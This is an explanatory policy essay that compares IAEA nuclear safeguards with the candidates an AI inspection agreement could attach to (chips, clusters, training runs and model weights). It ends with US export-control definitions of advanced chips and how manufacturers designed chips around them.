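# What an AI inspection agreement should attach to: chips, clusters, training runs or model weights, judged against nuclear safeguards

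## How nuclear safeguards define what is inspected and where control begins

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses nuclear safeguards to check that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. States declare their uranium, thorium and plutonium, keep accounts of it, and admit inspectors who compare the accounts with the material actually present. Researchers and some officials have proposed a similar system for advanced artificial intelligence, so that one country could verify what another is building, but none exists yet. Anyone drafting such an agreement must first decide what thing the duties attach to and from what stage in its life they apply in full.

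The safeguarded object is the thing that reporting duties and inspection rights attach to. The starting point of safeguards is the stage at which the full set of controls begins to apply. For AI, the four main candidates for the object are advanced chips, the clusters that operators build from them, the training runs that produce AI models, and the numerical weights that make up a finished model. For nuclear energy, about a page of legal text defines both the object and the starting point, and the IAEA has worked with that text for more than fifty years.

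### The object: nuclear material

Safeguards apply to nuclear material, which Article XX of the IAEA's 1956 founding treaty, its Statute, divides into two classes. Special fissionable material comprises plutonium-239, uranium-233, uranium enriched in the isotopes 235 or 233, and anything that contains one of these. (Isotopes are varieties of one element that differ in their number of neutrons.) Source material is what states use to make special fissionable material: natural uranium, uranium depleted in isotope 235, and thorium, whether as metal, alloy, chemical compound or concentrate. Nobody can build a bomb directly from source material. It must first be enriched, which raises the share of uranium-235, or put in a reactor, where uranium-238 captures neutrons and turns into plutonium-239, and thorium turns into uranium-233.

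A laboratory can determine which of the two classes a uranium sample belongs to by measuring it, regardless of who owns the uranium, what they intend to do with it or how good their engineers are. Uranium counts as enriched once its ratio of isotopes 235 and 233 to isotope 238 exceeds the natural ratio of 235 to 238, so uranium at 1 per cent is already special fissionable material. The better-known threshold of 20 per cent, which separates low from high enriched uranium, matters instead for the quantities that concern inspectors.

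A country's whole nuclear industry comes under inspection through a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the Agency, not through the Statute alone. States that joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) without nuclear weapons of their own conclude these agreements, which follow the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 112 of that document adopts the Article XX definitions with two qualifications. First, "source material" does not include ore or ore residue; without this exclusion, natural uranium still in the ground might arguably have qualified. Second, although Article XX lets the Board of Governors, the IAEA's executive body of member states, add other materials to either class, an addition made after an agreement is in force binds the state only if the state accepts it.

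Under paragraph 2, the Agency has the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities on the state's territory, under its jurisdiction, or carried out under its control anywhere. The "exclusive purpose" of the safeguards is to check that nobody diverts this material to nuclear explosives. "All" includes material that the state has failed to declare, as the 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* explains. Because safeguards apply to "peaceful" activities, a state can take material out of them, under a special arrangement, for a military use that the treaty does not forbid, such as submarine propulsion. Because their purpose is "exclusive", inspectors do not assess commercial performance or a laboratory's other capabilities. Safeguards cover buildings and machines because material passes through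 them. Under paragraph 8, the state gives the Agency only the information about a facility that it needs to safeguard the material inside.

The IAEA's older safeguards agreements, which it calls item-specific, attach to whatever the parties list, which can include nuclear material, heavy water, equipment, whole facilities or information. The IAEA's safeguards system of 1961 covered reactors of less than 100 megawatts of thermal power and the material in them, and later versions added larger reactors, reprocessing plants and fuel factories. Item-specific agreements still exist for states without a comprehensive agreement. They cover a listed reactor but not an unconnected one that the state builds next door. A comprehensive agreement needs no list, since new material falls under its definition as soon as it exists.

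A third arrangement covers the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), which are not required to conclude a comprehensive agreement. Each has instead concluded a voluntary offer agreement, under which the state lists eligible civilian facilities and the IAEA selects from the list. This should make drafters of an AI inspection agreement cautious, because the United States and China would be the obvious first parties and neither has accepted paragraph 2 for its own nuclear industry.

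### The starting point: paragraphs 33 and 34

The definition alone would apply full controls to every drum of uranium concentrate at every mill. The IAEA model text avoids this with two paragraphs under the heading "Starting point of safeguards". Paragraph 33 excludes all material in mining or ore processing from safeguards.

Under paragraph 34(a) and (b), uranium or thorium that has not reached the starting point has to be reported only when it crosses a border. A state that exports such material to a non-nuclear-weapon state, directly or through another country, must tell the Agency its quantity, composition and destination. A state that imports it must report the quantity and composition. Neither has to report if the trade is for specifically non-nuclear purposes. These reports do not oblige anyone to open an account for the material, and they do not trigger routine inspections.

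Under 34(c), the full procedures apply when nuclear material of a composition and purity suitable for enrichment or fuel fabrication leaves the plant or process stage that produced it. They also apply when a state imports such material, or any nuclear material from a later stage of the fuel cycle. The clause thus combines a quality test with an event. The test is whether the material is suitable for these uses, so uranium pure enough to enrich meets it even if its owner plans only to store it. The event is the material's departure from a known place, which an operator can log and an inspector can check afterwards, although the IAEA has since moved that place further upstream in practice.

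Uranium ore concentrate shows why the definition of nuclear material should be separate from the starting point for full safeguards procedures. The IAEA glossary classes concentrate as source material, which makes it nuclear material under Article XX. But a state can hold tonnes of it without owing the full procedures, because it is not yet pure enough for 34(c). With a single clause, the drafters would have had to either count concentrate from the mill onwards or leave it out of the agreement altogether. Using two clauses let them include it with lighter requirements.

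Control starts after the mine because, under paragraph 6(c) of the IAEA text, the Agency should concentrate verification on the stages that involve material from which weapons "could readily be made", and keep it to a minimum for the rest. Uranium fresh from the mill is several industrial steps away from a weapon. But a state with its own mine and a secret conversion plant could move concentrate from one to the other without crossing a border, and so without sending any notice under 34(a) or (b). The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose model text the Board approved in May 1997, narrows that gap by requiring information about earlier stages, but does not change where control starts.

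### One batch of uranium, from mine to enrichment plant

Suppose a mine in one country produces ore containing 20 tonnes of natural uranium. The buyer is in a second country, which has a conversion plant and an enrichment plant. Neither country has nuclear weapons, and both have comprehensive safeguards agreements.

The first country has no obligations under its comprehensive agreement for uranium that is still in the rock or being trucked to the mill as ore. Ore does not count as source material. If the country has an Additional Protocol in force, it gives the IAEA specified information about its uranium mines and concentration plants.

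The mill extracts a crude oxide, U3O8, known as yellowcake. Unlike the ore, this concentrate is legally source material, but the duties under the comprehensive agreement stay the same because paragraph 33 excludes ore processing. Under the Additional Protocol, the state also provides information on source material that has not reached the purity in paragraph 34(c), including material in non-nuclear use.

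Now suppose the mill sells the yellowcake to a foreign buyer in a non-nuclear-weapon state. The exporting country notifies the Agency of the quantity, composition and destination, and the importing country notifies it of the quantity and composition, so the Agency receives two independent figures for the same 20 tonnes. A domestic sale would require no notice under paragraph 34. If the buyer were in a nuclear-weapon state, the exporting country would have to give notice under 34(a) only if the uranium was going on from there to a non-nuclear-weapon state.

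At the conversion plant, the operator turns yellowcake into uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants use. The importing country has already supplied design information about this plant. Under the original arrangements, it would have sent a preliminary version 180 days before nuclear material entered the plant. Since the Board approved a change in 1992, a state reports a new facility as soon as it decides to build it or authorises its construction. When the purified hexafluoride leaves the stage that produced it, 34(c) applies, and the state records the uranium as a receipt at the starting point of safeguards. Under the IAEA model text, it must report the change within 30 days after the end of the month, and it keeps the underlying records for at least five years.

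From here on, every movement of the material is recorded in the accounts. When the hexafluoride goes to the enrichment plant, the conversion plant records a decrease, the enrichment plant records an increase, and any difference between the shipper's stated weight and the receiver's measured weight is entered separately. If the enrichment plant were in a third country, the state would also have to give notice, normally at least two weeks before the material is prepared for shipping. This requirement applies above one effective kilogram, a unit that weights material by its significance for weapons. A kilogram of plutonium is one effective kilogram. Natural uranium counts at one ten-thousandth of its weight, so the 20 tonnes equal two effective kilograms and the state would have to give notice.

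The enrichment plant splits the batch in two. The enriched product becomes special fissionable material under Article XX, while the leftover depleted uranium is still source material and stays in the accounts. The product is now recorded in grams of uranium and grams of the fissile isotopes in it, rather than in kilograms of uranium. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, effective kilograms are the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment, expressed as a fraction. One tonne at 5 per cent counts as 2.5 effective kilograms, compared with 0.1 for one tonne of natural uranium. Controls continue until the material leaves the accounts in a way the agreement allows, such as consumption or transfer to another state.

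### Material accountancy

Paragraph 29 of the IAEA text makes material accountancy "a safeguards measure of fundamental importance", with containment and surveillance (seals and cameras, mostly) as complements. It is bookkeeping with physical measurement behind it. The operator divides a plant into material balance areas, which are zones drawn so that someone can measure whatever enters or leaves and can take stock of what is inside. Between two stocktakings the operator records every change. At the end the books predict how much should be there, the operator measures how much is there, and the difference is the material unaccounted for:

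material unaccounted for = (opening stock + increases − decreases) − measured closing stock

In a hypothetical example, a plant starts the period with 50,000 kilograms of natural uranium, receives 20,000 and ships 18,000, so its records should show 52,000. The operator measures 51,960, which leaves 40 kilograms unaccounted for. Weighing, sampling and chemical analysis all have errors, and some uranium always clings to pipes and filters, so a difference of exactly zero would be suspicious. A gap of 40 kilograms is unremarkable if the combined measurement error has a standard deviation of 50 kilograms, but if the standard deviation is 5 kilograms, the gap is eight times as large and needs an explanation. The state and its operators make this comparison first, and the IAEA verifies their accounts with independent measurements.

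This is why paragraph 30 requires the Agency's technical conclusion to state the amount of material unaccounted for (MUF) in each area over a given period, with its limits of accuracy. The IAEA lists "diversion into MUF" among the known methods of concealment, in which the diverter takes amounts small enough to pass for measurement error. The problem is worst in plants that handle loose powder, liquid or gas. In most reactors the fuel sits in sealed assemblies that inspectors can identify and count, so accountancy is closer to checking items against an inventory.

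Accountancy has a second limit, which more accurate measurement cannot fix. It can reveal that declared material is missing, but it reveals little about material that was never declared. The Agency had to confront this limit after undeclared nuclear material and activities were discovered in some states with comprehensive agreements. In 1993 it began a programme to check that declarations were complete as well as correct, and that programme led to the Additional Protocol.

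### How much, and how soon

Inspectors could never finish tracing every missing gram, so paragraph 28 sets the objective as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" to weapons "or for purposes unknown". Because of that last phrase, the Agency does not have to prove what became of the material. "Timely" and "significant" must each be defined by a number.

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material for which the IAEA cannot exclude the possibility of making a nuclear explosive device. It allows for losses in processing and manufacture, so it is not the same thing as a critical mass. The values currently in use are these:

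| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium (with less than 80% plutonium-238) | 8 kg of plutonium |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg of uranium-233 |
| High enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235, including natural and depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes of thorium |

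The 20-tonne batch of natural uranium from the mine was two significant quantities. The 40 kilograms missing from the invented plant are less than half a per cent of one, but 40 kilograms of missing plutonium would be five. The figures in the table range from 8 kilograms to 20 tonnes because each is the amount of a different starting material that a weapon-maker would need to begin with.

The IAEA also sets its timeliness standard by working backwards from the weapon. It estimates a conversion time for each form of material, the time a state would need to turn it into the metal components of a device. For plutonium or high enriched uranium already in metal form, the estimate is seven to ten days. Pure oxides and similar compounds take one to three weeks, plutonium or high enriched uranium in irradiated fuel one to three months, and low enriched or natural uranium and thorium three to twelve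 months. The IAEA assumes that the state has already built every plant, tested the processes and prepared the non-nuclear parts of the device, and it excludes the time for transport and final assembly.

The IAEA derived its timeliness detection goals from conversion times. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, a critique of the system, quotes the Agency's definition of these goals as target detection times for particular categories of material, which the Agency uses to set how often inspectors visit. Material that could be turned into a bomb within days requires more frequent visits than material that would take most of a year. The inspection goal for a facility has a quantity component, which covers the loss of a significant quantity over a whole accounting period and so catches gradual removal, and a timeliness component, which covers abrupt removal of the same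 amount. The IAEA now also analyses individual states' plausible paths to a weapon and sets performance targets along them, but it still uses the significant quantity as its yardstick.

All these figures rest on the physical fact that a nuclear explosion requires a minimum amount of certain materials. The point where safeguards begin, the weight given to each kilogram and the timing of inspections all reflect estimates of how far the material in a given drum or fuel rod is from being that amount in usable form.

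### The terms an AI agreement would use

No treaty defines the objects that an AI agreement might cover. The terms for them have their ordinary technical meanings here, which a treaty would have to make more precise.

An AI chip is a processor suited to training or running large AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the leading GPU designer is the American firm Nvidia. Google designs its own type of AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU). AI chips are useful because they do very many simple multiplications at once. Chips differ in speed, so analysts often convert a stock of them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022.

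A compute cluster is a set of AI chips placed or networked so that they can work on one task. Training a large model means splitting the work across thousands of chips that constantly exchange partial results, and the links between them matter almost as much as the chips. A cluster usually occupies a data centre or part of one, though operators can join several buildings. The same cluster may train a model one month and answer customers' questions the next.

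A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one elementary piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. Engineers measure the computation spent on training as a total number of FLOP, which is different from a chip's speed in operations per second. For example, if 10,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), they perform roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP in total. A compute threshold is an amount of computation, or of computing capacity, above which a legal duty applies.

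A training run is a computation that sets or changes a model's weights. The weights start as arbitrary numbers. The computation processes a piece of data and adjusts the weights slightly to bring the model's next output closer to the target, and a large run repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers often follow the first and longest run with shorter ones that adapt the model to particular tasks. Using the finished model, called inference, does not change the weights.

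Model weights are the numbers set during training. They determine how the model behaves, and ordinary software can run the model from them. They are stored as a file, and a copy works exactly as well as the original. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

### The diplomatic position at the end of 2026

No international body has a mandate to inspect chips, clusters, training runs or model weights. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have come no closer than agreeing to talk. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. In the official texts, both included in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the subject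 "SI", for "super intelligence", while the Chinese State Council called it "AI". InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek account of the White House announcement, reports that the channel had no starting date and that it was still unclear which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share.

By 11 November little of this had become more definite, at least in public. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a direct channel the two countries "are establishing" for prompt warning of serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. Neither measure involves declarations or inspectors, and any result of the November exchange would have to add both before the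 dialogue resembled safeguards.

Even a channel for reporting AI incidents needs a definition of an incident and a threshold for reporting one. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, who expects that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations will allow.

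## Testing whether anything in AI resembles nuclear material

The IAEA's model agreement gives no criteria for choosing what to inspect, because the choice of uranium, thorium and plutonium was obvious. Someone drafting an agreement for AI does have to choose. The features that make nuclear material workable as a safeguarded object suggest six tests:

1. Necessity: nobody can bring about the feared outcome without the object.
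2. Countability: inspectors can put a number on how much of it a state has, and check that number.
3. Location: inspectors can find it and can tell when it has moved.
4. Resistance to copying and replacement: a unit in one place is not also somewhere else, and nothing outside the definition does the same job.
5. Closeness to the danger: little time or work separates the object from the feared outcome.
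6. Discretion: inspectors can check it without learning secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement.

### How nuclear material scores

Necessity is the strongest argument for attaching inspections to nuclear material. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), Afina and Lewis point out that nobody can make a nuclear weapon without special materials such as plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Baker, in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), says that obtaining these materials is also the hardest step, and that designing and assembling a bomb is relatively simple. Sastry and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), cite historical research showing that access to weapon designs is often not enough for proliferation. A treaty can therefore control the material without restricting most of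 the knowledge.

Uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they emit radiation and are easy to count, within measurement error. Inspectors can detect tiny traces of them during routine visits. Even so, the IAEA needs a lot of equipment to keep track of what states have declared. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, reports that the agency uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals.

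Nuclear safeguards nevertheless have their worst record on the location test. Baker notes that inspectors working under comprehensive agreements alone repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, and that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. He finds no known major failure in states that have added the Additional Protocol.

Nuclear material resists copying, since a kilogram of plutonium can't be in two vaults at once. A state without plutonium can enrich uranium or irradiate thorium as a replacement, but the definition of nuclear material covers uranium and thorium too. How close the material is to use in a weapon depends on its form, as the IAEA's conversion times reflect.

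Nuclear material passes the discretion test, with qualifications. Weighing a cylinder of uranium and measuring its isotopes reveals little else, but the building around it may contain commercial secrets. Baker lists protecting state and commercial secrets among the pressures that shaped every kind of nuclear verification. For warheads, which are themselves secret, engineers have developed "information barriers". Sastry and colleagues explain that these give an inspector just enough information to confirm compliance and hold back the rest.

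### What would count as the uranium of AI

Researchers who look for a counterpart to uranium in AI usually settle on chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the comparison most bluntly, describing the main goal of compute security as "to treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Chips and nuclear material both have civilian and dangerous uses, require heavy investment, and come in measurable quantities from a few suppliers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) extends the comparison to inspection methods. It likens a register of chips to material accountancy, and monitoring a data centre's power use to environmental sampling, the search for traces of nuclear material around a site. The same paper concedes that chips give off no radiation, so radiation detectors at a border would not find smuggled ones.

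In a footnote, Sastry and colleagues suggest a different match. A chip processes data, so it is less like uranium than like a centrifuge, the machine that spins uranium gas to separate its isotopes. On this reading, a data centre corresponds to an enrichment plant, a training run to a period of enrichment, and the model weights to the enriched product. Sastry and colleagues compare models below some level of capability to low-enriched uranium and models above it to highly enriched uranium.

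*Superintelligence Strategy* likens chip manufacturing to enrichment, which puts the sensitive step before the chip reaches a customer. If training is the equivalent of enrichment instead, that step happens after delivery, and a register of chips is closer to a list of centrifuges than to a record of bomb material.

An inspector at an enrichment plant can sample the product and measure its enrichment, but nothing comparable exists for computation. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a study of how governments might run a single AI project securely, notes that inspectors at a data centre "would find no physical traces" that distinguish permitted from prohibited computations. The closest equivalent to an enrichment level is a model's capability, which evaluators have to estimate by testing the model.

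An agreement that treats weights as the finished product would apply closest to the danger, because users run the weights. But the comparison with uranium is weakest for weights. Sastry and colleagues find no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of weights, after which someone with moderate expertise can use a model without the computing power needed to train it.

### Why one definition cannot follow AI from start to finish

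The uranium that leaves a conversion plant is the same uranium that later sits in a reactor, apart from what enrichment separates out, so one definition can cover it at every stage. Chips, however, do not turn into weights during a training run. Every chip is still in its rack afterward, and the weights are a new item that does not appear in any inventory of chips.

Suppose a data centre starts the quarter with 10,000 chips, receives 500 and sends away 200. Its records should show 10,300, and if inspectors count 10,300, every chip is accounted for. The count would be the same whether the chips were used to answer customers' questions or to train a model that the treaty forbids. In a nuclear plant, turning declared material into a weapon means removing it, which leaves a gap in the accounts. Chip accounting would catch theft and smuggling, but not misuse of chips that stay in the data centre.

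The draft agreement on superintelligence deals with this by adding checks on how hardware is used. It aims to prevent large-scale training, which, according to its commentary, can be done by ensuring either that nobody has the necessary hardware or that nobody uses it for such training. The agreement permits existing AI services to continue, so inspectors need to be able to verify use as well as possession.

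An agreement could therefore attach to a different object at each stage, and each object allows a different form of cheating. A smuggler can remove chips from the register. An operator can build a cluster in secret, or use a declared one for an undeclared purpose. A developer can understate the size of a training run. A thief can copy weights out of a building and leave the original file untouched. A drafter has to either pick one of these objects or define several and write rules to connect them.

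### Which objections reach which candidates

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" usually attack the analogy as a whole, but anyone drafting an agreement needs to know which objects each objection applies to. If an objection applies equally to chips, clusters, training runs and weights, it is a reason to doubt the whole project. If it applies more to some than to others, it may help the drafter choose among them.

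Disagreement about the danger affects all four. In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (2023), Stewart argues that states act together only once they agree that a threat is credible and can define it, and that nobody has yet established credible paths by which AI could destroy the world. In 2023, Afina and Lewis likewise saw no hard scientific evidence of catastrophic risk. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Belfield replies that governments need not speculate, because testing successive models will produce evidence. That is reasonable, but states could accept the same results and still disagree about what they mean.

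Stewart's point also implies that nobody can apply the necessity test until the agreement names the outcome it is meant to prevent. Building a new, more powerful model takes large numbers of chips, at least with present methods, while terrorists who want to misuse an existing model need its weights and far fewer chips. An agreement that names only "AI risk" gives no basis for choosing between chips and weights.

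The objection that AI is intangible applies fully to model weights but hardly at all to chips or clusters. A training run falls in between, since it is a computation but occupies physical machines and draws power while it lasts. Afina and Lewis raise the objection, calling AI "essentially software-based" and concluding that methods like the IAEA's would not work. Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?* reports that Stewart raised the same difficulty. Belfield accepts the point for the trained model but not for the process that produces it. He projected in 2024 that by 2030, if growth continued, the largest training run could use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4, tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people needs.

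In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), an article for AI Frontiers, Horowitz and Kahn argue that no input to AI is as easy to keep from others as plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly taken advanced Nvidia chips into China on a large scale, and Chinese firms may eventually learn to make their own. Technical knowledge can be copied indefinitely, and better algorithms can reduce the need for chips.

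The reply rests on the supply chain. Each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. He therefore proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only states that accept inspection could import the best chips. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, also thinks the comparison with nuclear technology is better than many people suppose. He observes that there are nine nuclear powers, but only one firm, TSMC of Taiwan, makes the most advanced chips, and only one, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines TSMC depends on.

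Brundage compares makers of equipment with owners of weapons, so Belfield's comparison is better evidence. The two are not independent sources, since both co-wrote the paper by Sastry and colleagues from which Belfield takes the nuclear figures. Still, the concentration is real, and Horowitz and Kahn accept that it exists for now. Smuggling does not prove them right, because North Korea also used illegal networks and few people conclude that nuclear controls are worthless. Their prediction about Chinese manufacturing is a more serious objection, because a second complete supply chain would remove the exporters' leverage. China could still declare its factories under a treaty, so losing that leverage would hurt a supplier cartel more than an inspection agreement that included China.

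This objection affects the candidates differently. Weights are directly exposed to copying. Chips, clusters and training runs are harder to copy, but each becomes less useful as an object of inspection when developers find ways to do more with less hardware. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved significantly, training could be spread across many sites, or extra computation stopped producing better models.

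A problem with every candidate is that it has many uses, whereas nuclear material has few. Klyman and Piliero (2024) write in *AI and the A-bomb* that no "mode" separates peaceful AI from the harmful kind, and that a system that helps chemists find drugs could help someone make a neurotoxin. They exaggerate the contrast when they describe reprocessing as having no peaceful purpose, since civilian plants do it under safeguards, but the difference is still large. An inspector who finds a chip, a cluster, a record of a training run or a file of weights has learned little about what it is for. The agreement would have to rely on size, tested capability or declared use to separate what it restricts from what it allows.

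Horowitz and Kahn's remaining objection is that AI gains strategic value gradually, whereas even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position. They accept that superintelligence might change this, but consider it unproven. The objection also applies to all four candidates (chips, clusters, training runs and model weights), because none has a counterpart to the significant quantity, which is based on the minimum amount of material physically needed for an explosion. Drafters could choose a threshold for any of the four, but would have to justify it on other grounds.

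Brundage is less confident about speed and scale than about the supply chain. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed for a "breakout time", the interval between deciding to build a weapon and having one, of about a year. For AI, he thinks it could conceivably be hours, minutes or even seconds for some specific but important changes, though it might also be months. He expects inspectors could follow the ten largest data centres, but would find the top hundred much harder and the top thousand harder still. These are informed guesses, but they suggest that an object could pass the location test at the largest data centres and fail it at smaller ones.

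The remaining issue is private ownership. Klyman and Piliero report that firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. Private ownership need not be a legal obstacle, because a comprehensive safeguards agreement binds the state, whoever owns the uranium, and the state must make its companies comply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly treats the location of chips as more important than their ownership. The practical difficulty is secrecy. Belfield recounts that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. AI companies could resist inspection of chips, clusters, training runs or weights for the same reason, though they have the most to lose if inspectors see training methods or weights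 and the least if inspectors only count chips.

The nuclear analogy can be useful even when it isn't close. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw on the analogy and argues that learning why a nuclear method would fail for AI is itself useful. Baker is more hopeful about the methods themselves, and concludes that the foreseeable problems of verification could be reduced to levels that states managed in nuclear arms control. Engineers would first have to develop affordable inspection methods that protect secrets, and states would have to set up an initial system they can expand. But he limits the claim to training on large numbers of specialised chips, so it does not cover weights that have already spread.

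The grid below sets the six tests against the four candidates. Its cells stay empty until the evidence on each candidate is in.

| Test | Advanced chips | Compute clusters | Training runs | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary for the feared outcome | | | | |
| Countable | | | | |
| Locatable | | | | |
| Hard to copy or replace | | | | |
| Close enough to the danger | | | | |
| Checkable without exposing unrelated secrets | | | | |

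## Attaching the mandate to advanced chips

Drafters who attach an agreement to chips must decide for themselves which chips count as AI chips, because no physical property separates these from other processors the way isotope ratios separate enriched uranium from natural uranium. The chip in a games console also multiplies and adds numbers, and it differs from a data-centre chip mainly in its speed, its memory and how well it connects to other chips.

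### Three ways to write the definition

The simplest definition is a list of named products. An annex would name chips such as Nvidia's H100 and H200, AMD's MI325X and certain generations of Google's TPU, and an inspector would read the model number off the chip without having to measure anything. But the list would go out of date with every new release, and a manufacturer could avoid coverage by changing a chip's design slightly and renaming it.

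A performance formula avoids this because it also covers chips that nobody has designed yet. Any chip that scores above a set threshold is covered by the agreement from the day it leaves the factory. The drawback is that designers can build chips that score just below the threshold.

A design-purpose test classifies a chip by the purpose for which the manufacturer built or marketed it. It can exempt a fast graphics card bought for video games. However, it depends on the manufacturer's own description, and a buyer may use the card for something else.

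US export controls provide the best evidence on how such definitions fare. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, has classified advanced chips under entry 3A090, which now combines a formula with a purpose test. The entry restricts sales and gives inspectors no right of entry, but manufacturers have had billions of dollars to gain by finding gaps in its definition.

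### Total processing performance

The formula in 3A090 produces a score called total processing performance (TPP). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a correction that reprints the whole entry, defines it as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Datasheets count the multiplication and the addition separately, which is why the formula includes a factor of 2. In practice, TPP is the advertised speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each input.

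The H100 performs 989 trillion floating-point operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. The main threshold in 3A090 is 4,800, less than a third of that.

Bit length is in the formula because chips work faster on less precise numbers. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits can often perform 600 trillion at 8 bits, and both speeds give a TPP of 4,800. If the results differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts. The formula uses the highest speed the manufacturer claims, so BIS can classify a chip from its brochure. It excludes the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping multiplications by zero, and adds up the speeds of all the processing units on the chip.

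TPP measures only a chip's arithmetic performance. It leaves out how quickly the chip can fetch data from memory, which often limits how fast it can run a finished model, and how quickly it exchanges data with neighbouring chips, which matters for training.

### How Nvidia designed around the thresholds

The first version of the entry, in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), did take account of the links between chips. A chip fell under 3A090 only if it met a performance criterion, in most cases a score of 4,800 on much the same formula, and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but links of 400 gigabytes per second, and later the H800, a version of the H100 with similarly reduced links. Because a chip had to meet both conditions,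 Nvidia could take it out of the definition by weakening only one feature.

A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old criteria with two simpler paragraphs. It dropped link speed, and a TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself. It also added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced silicon in square millimetres. Without this second measure, a manufacturer could have sold small chips that each scored below 4,800, which the buyer could then combine.

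A hypothetical data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.7, which puts it in the strictest category. With the same TPP spread over 800 square millimetres, its density would be 2.5 and it would not be controlled. A manufacturer can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon made with older technology, because only area with modern, non-planar transistors counts.

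The 2023 rule also changed how BIS treats equipment that contains the chips. Previously, the controls covered "any other item" on the control list that met the performance parameters. BIS replaced this catch-all with explicit paragraphs in nine other entries. A treaty would need similar provisions because most AI chips are shipped inside servers.

Nvidia designed around the new thresholds as well. Its H20 performs 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which controls begin for a chip of its density. But the H20 has only about 15 per cent of the H100's TPP, while the H800 kept practically all of it. Manufacturers could still design to the threshold under the second definition, but they had to give up far more arithmetic performance to get below it. The H20 also kept fast memory, which the formula doesn't measure, so its TPP understates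 how well it runs models.

An inspection agreement might give manufacturers less reason than export controls do to redesign chips to stay below a threshold. A manufacturer can lose the Chinese market for a chip that exceeds the 3A090 threshold, but a chip covered by an inspection agreement might only need a registration number. The incentive to redesign would depend on how burdensome the agreement's requirements were.

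### The rule at the end of 2026

The BIS text of February 2025 sets these thresholds:

| Paragraph | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 with a density from 1.6 to below 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.c | High-bandwidth memory (the stacked memory that AI chips use) that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre |

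The purpose test narrows the first two paragraphs, which do not apply to a chip that scores below 4,800 and was not designed or marketed for data centres. A gaming chip that scores 4,800 or above meets the definition but may qualify for a licence exception.

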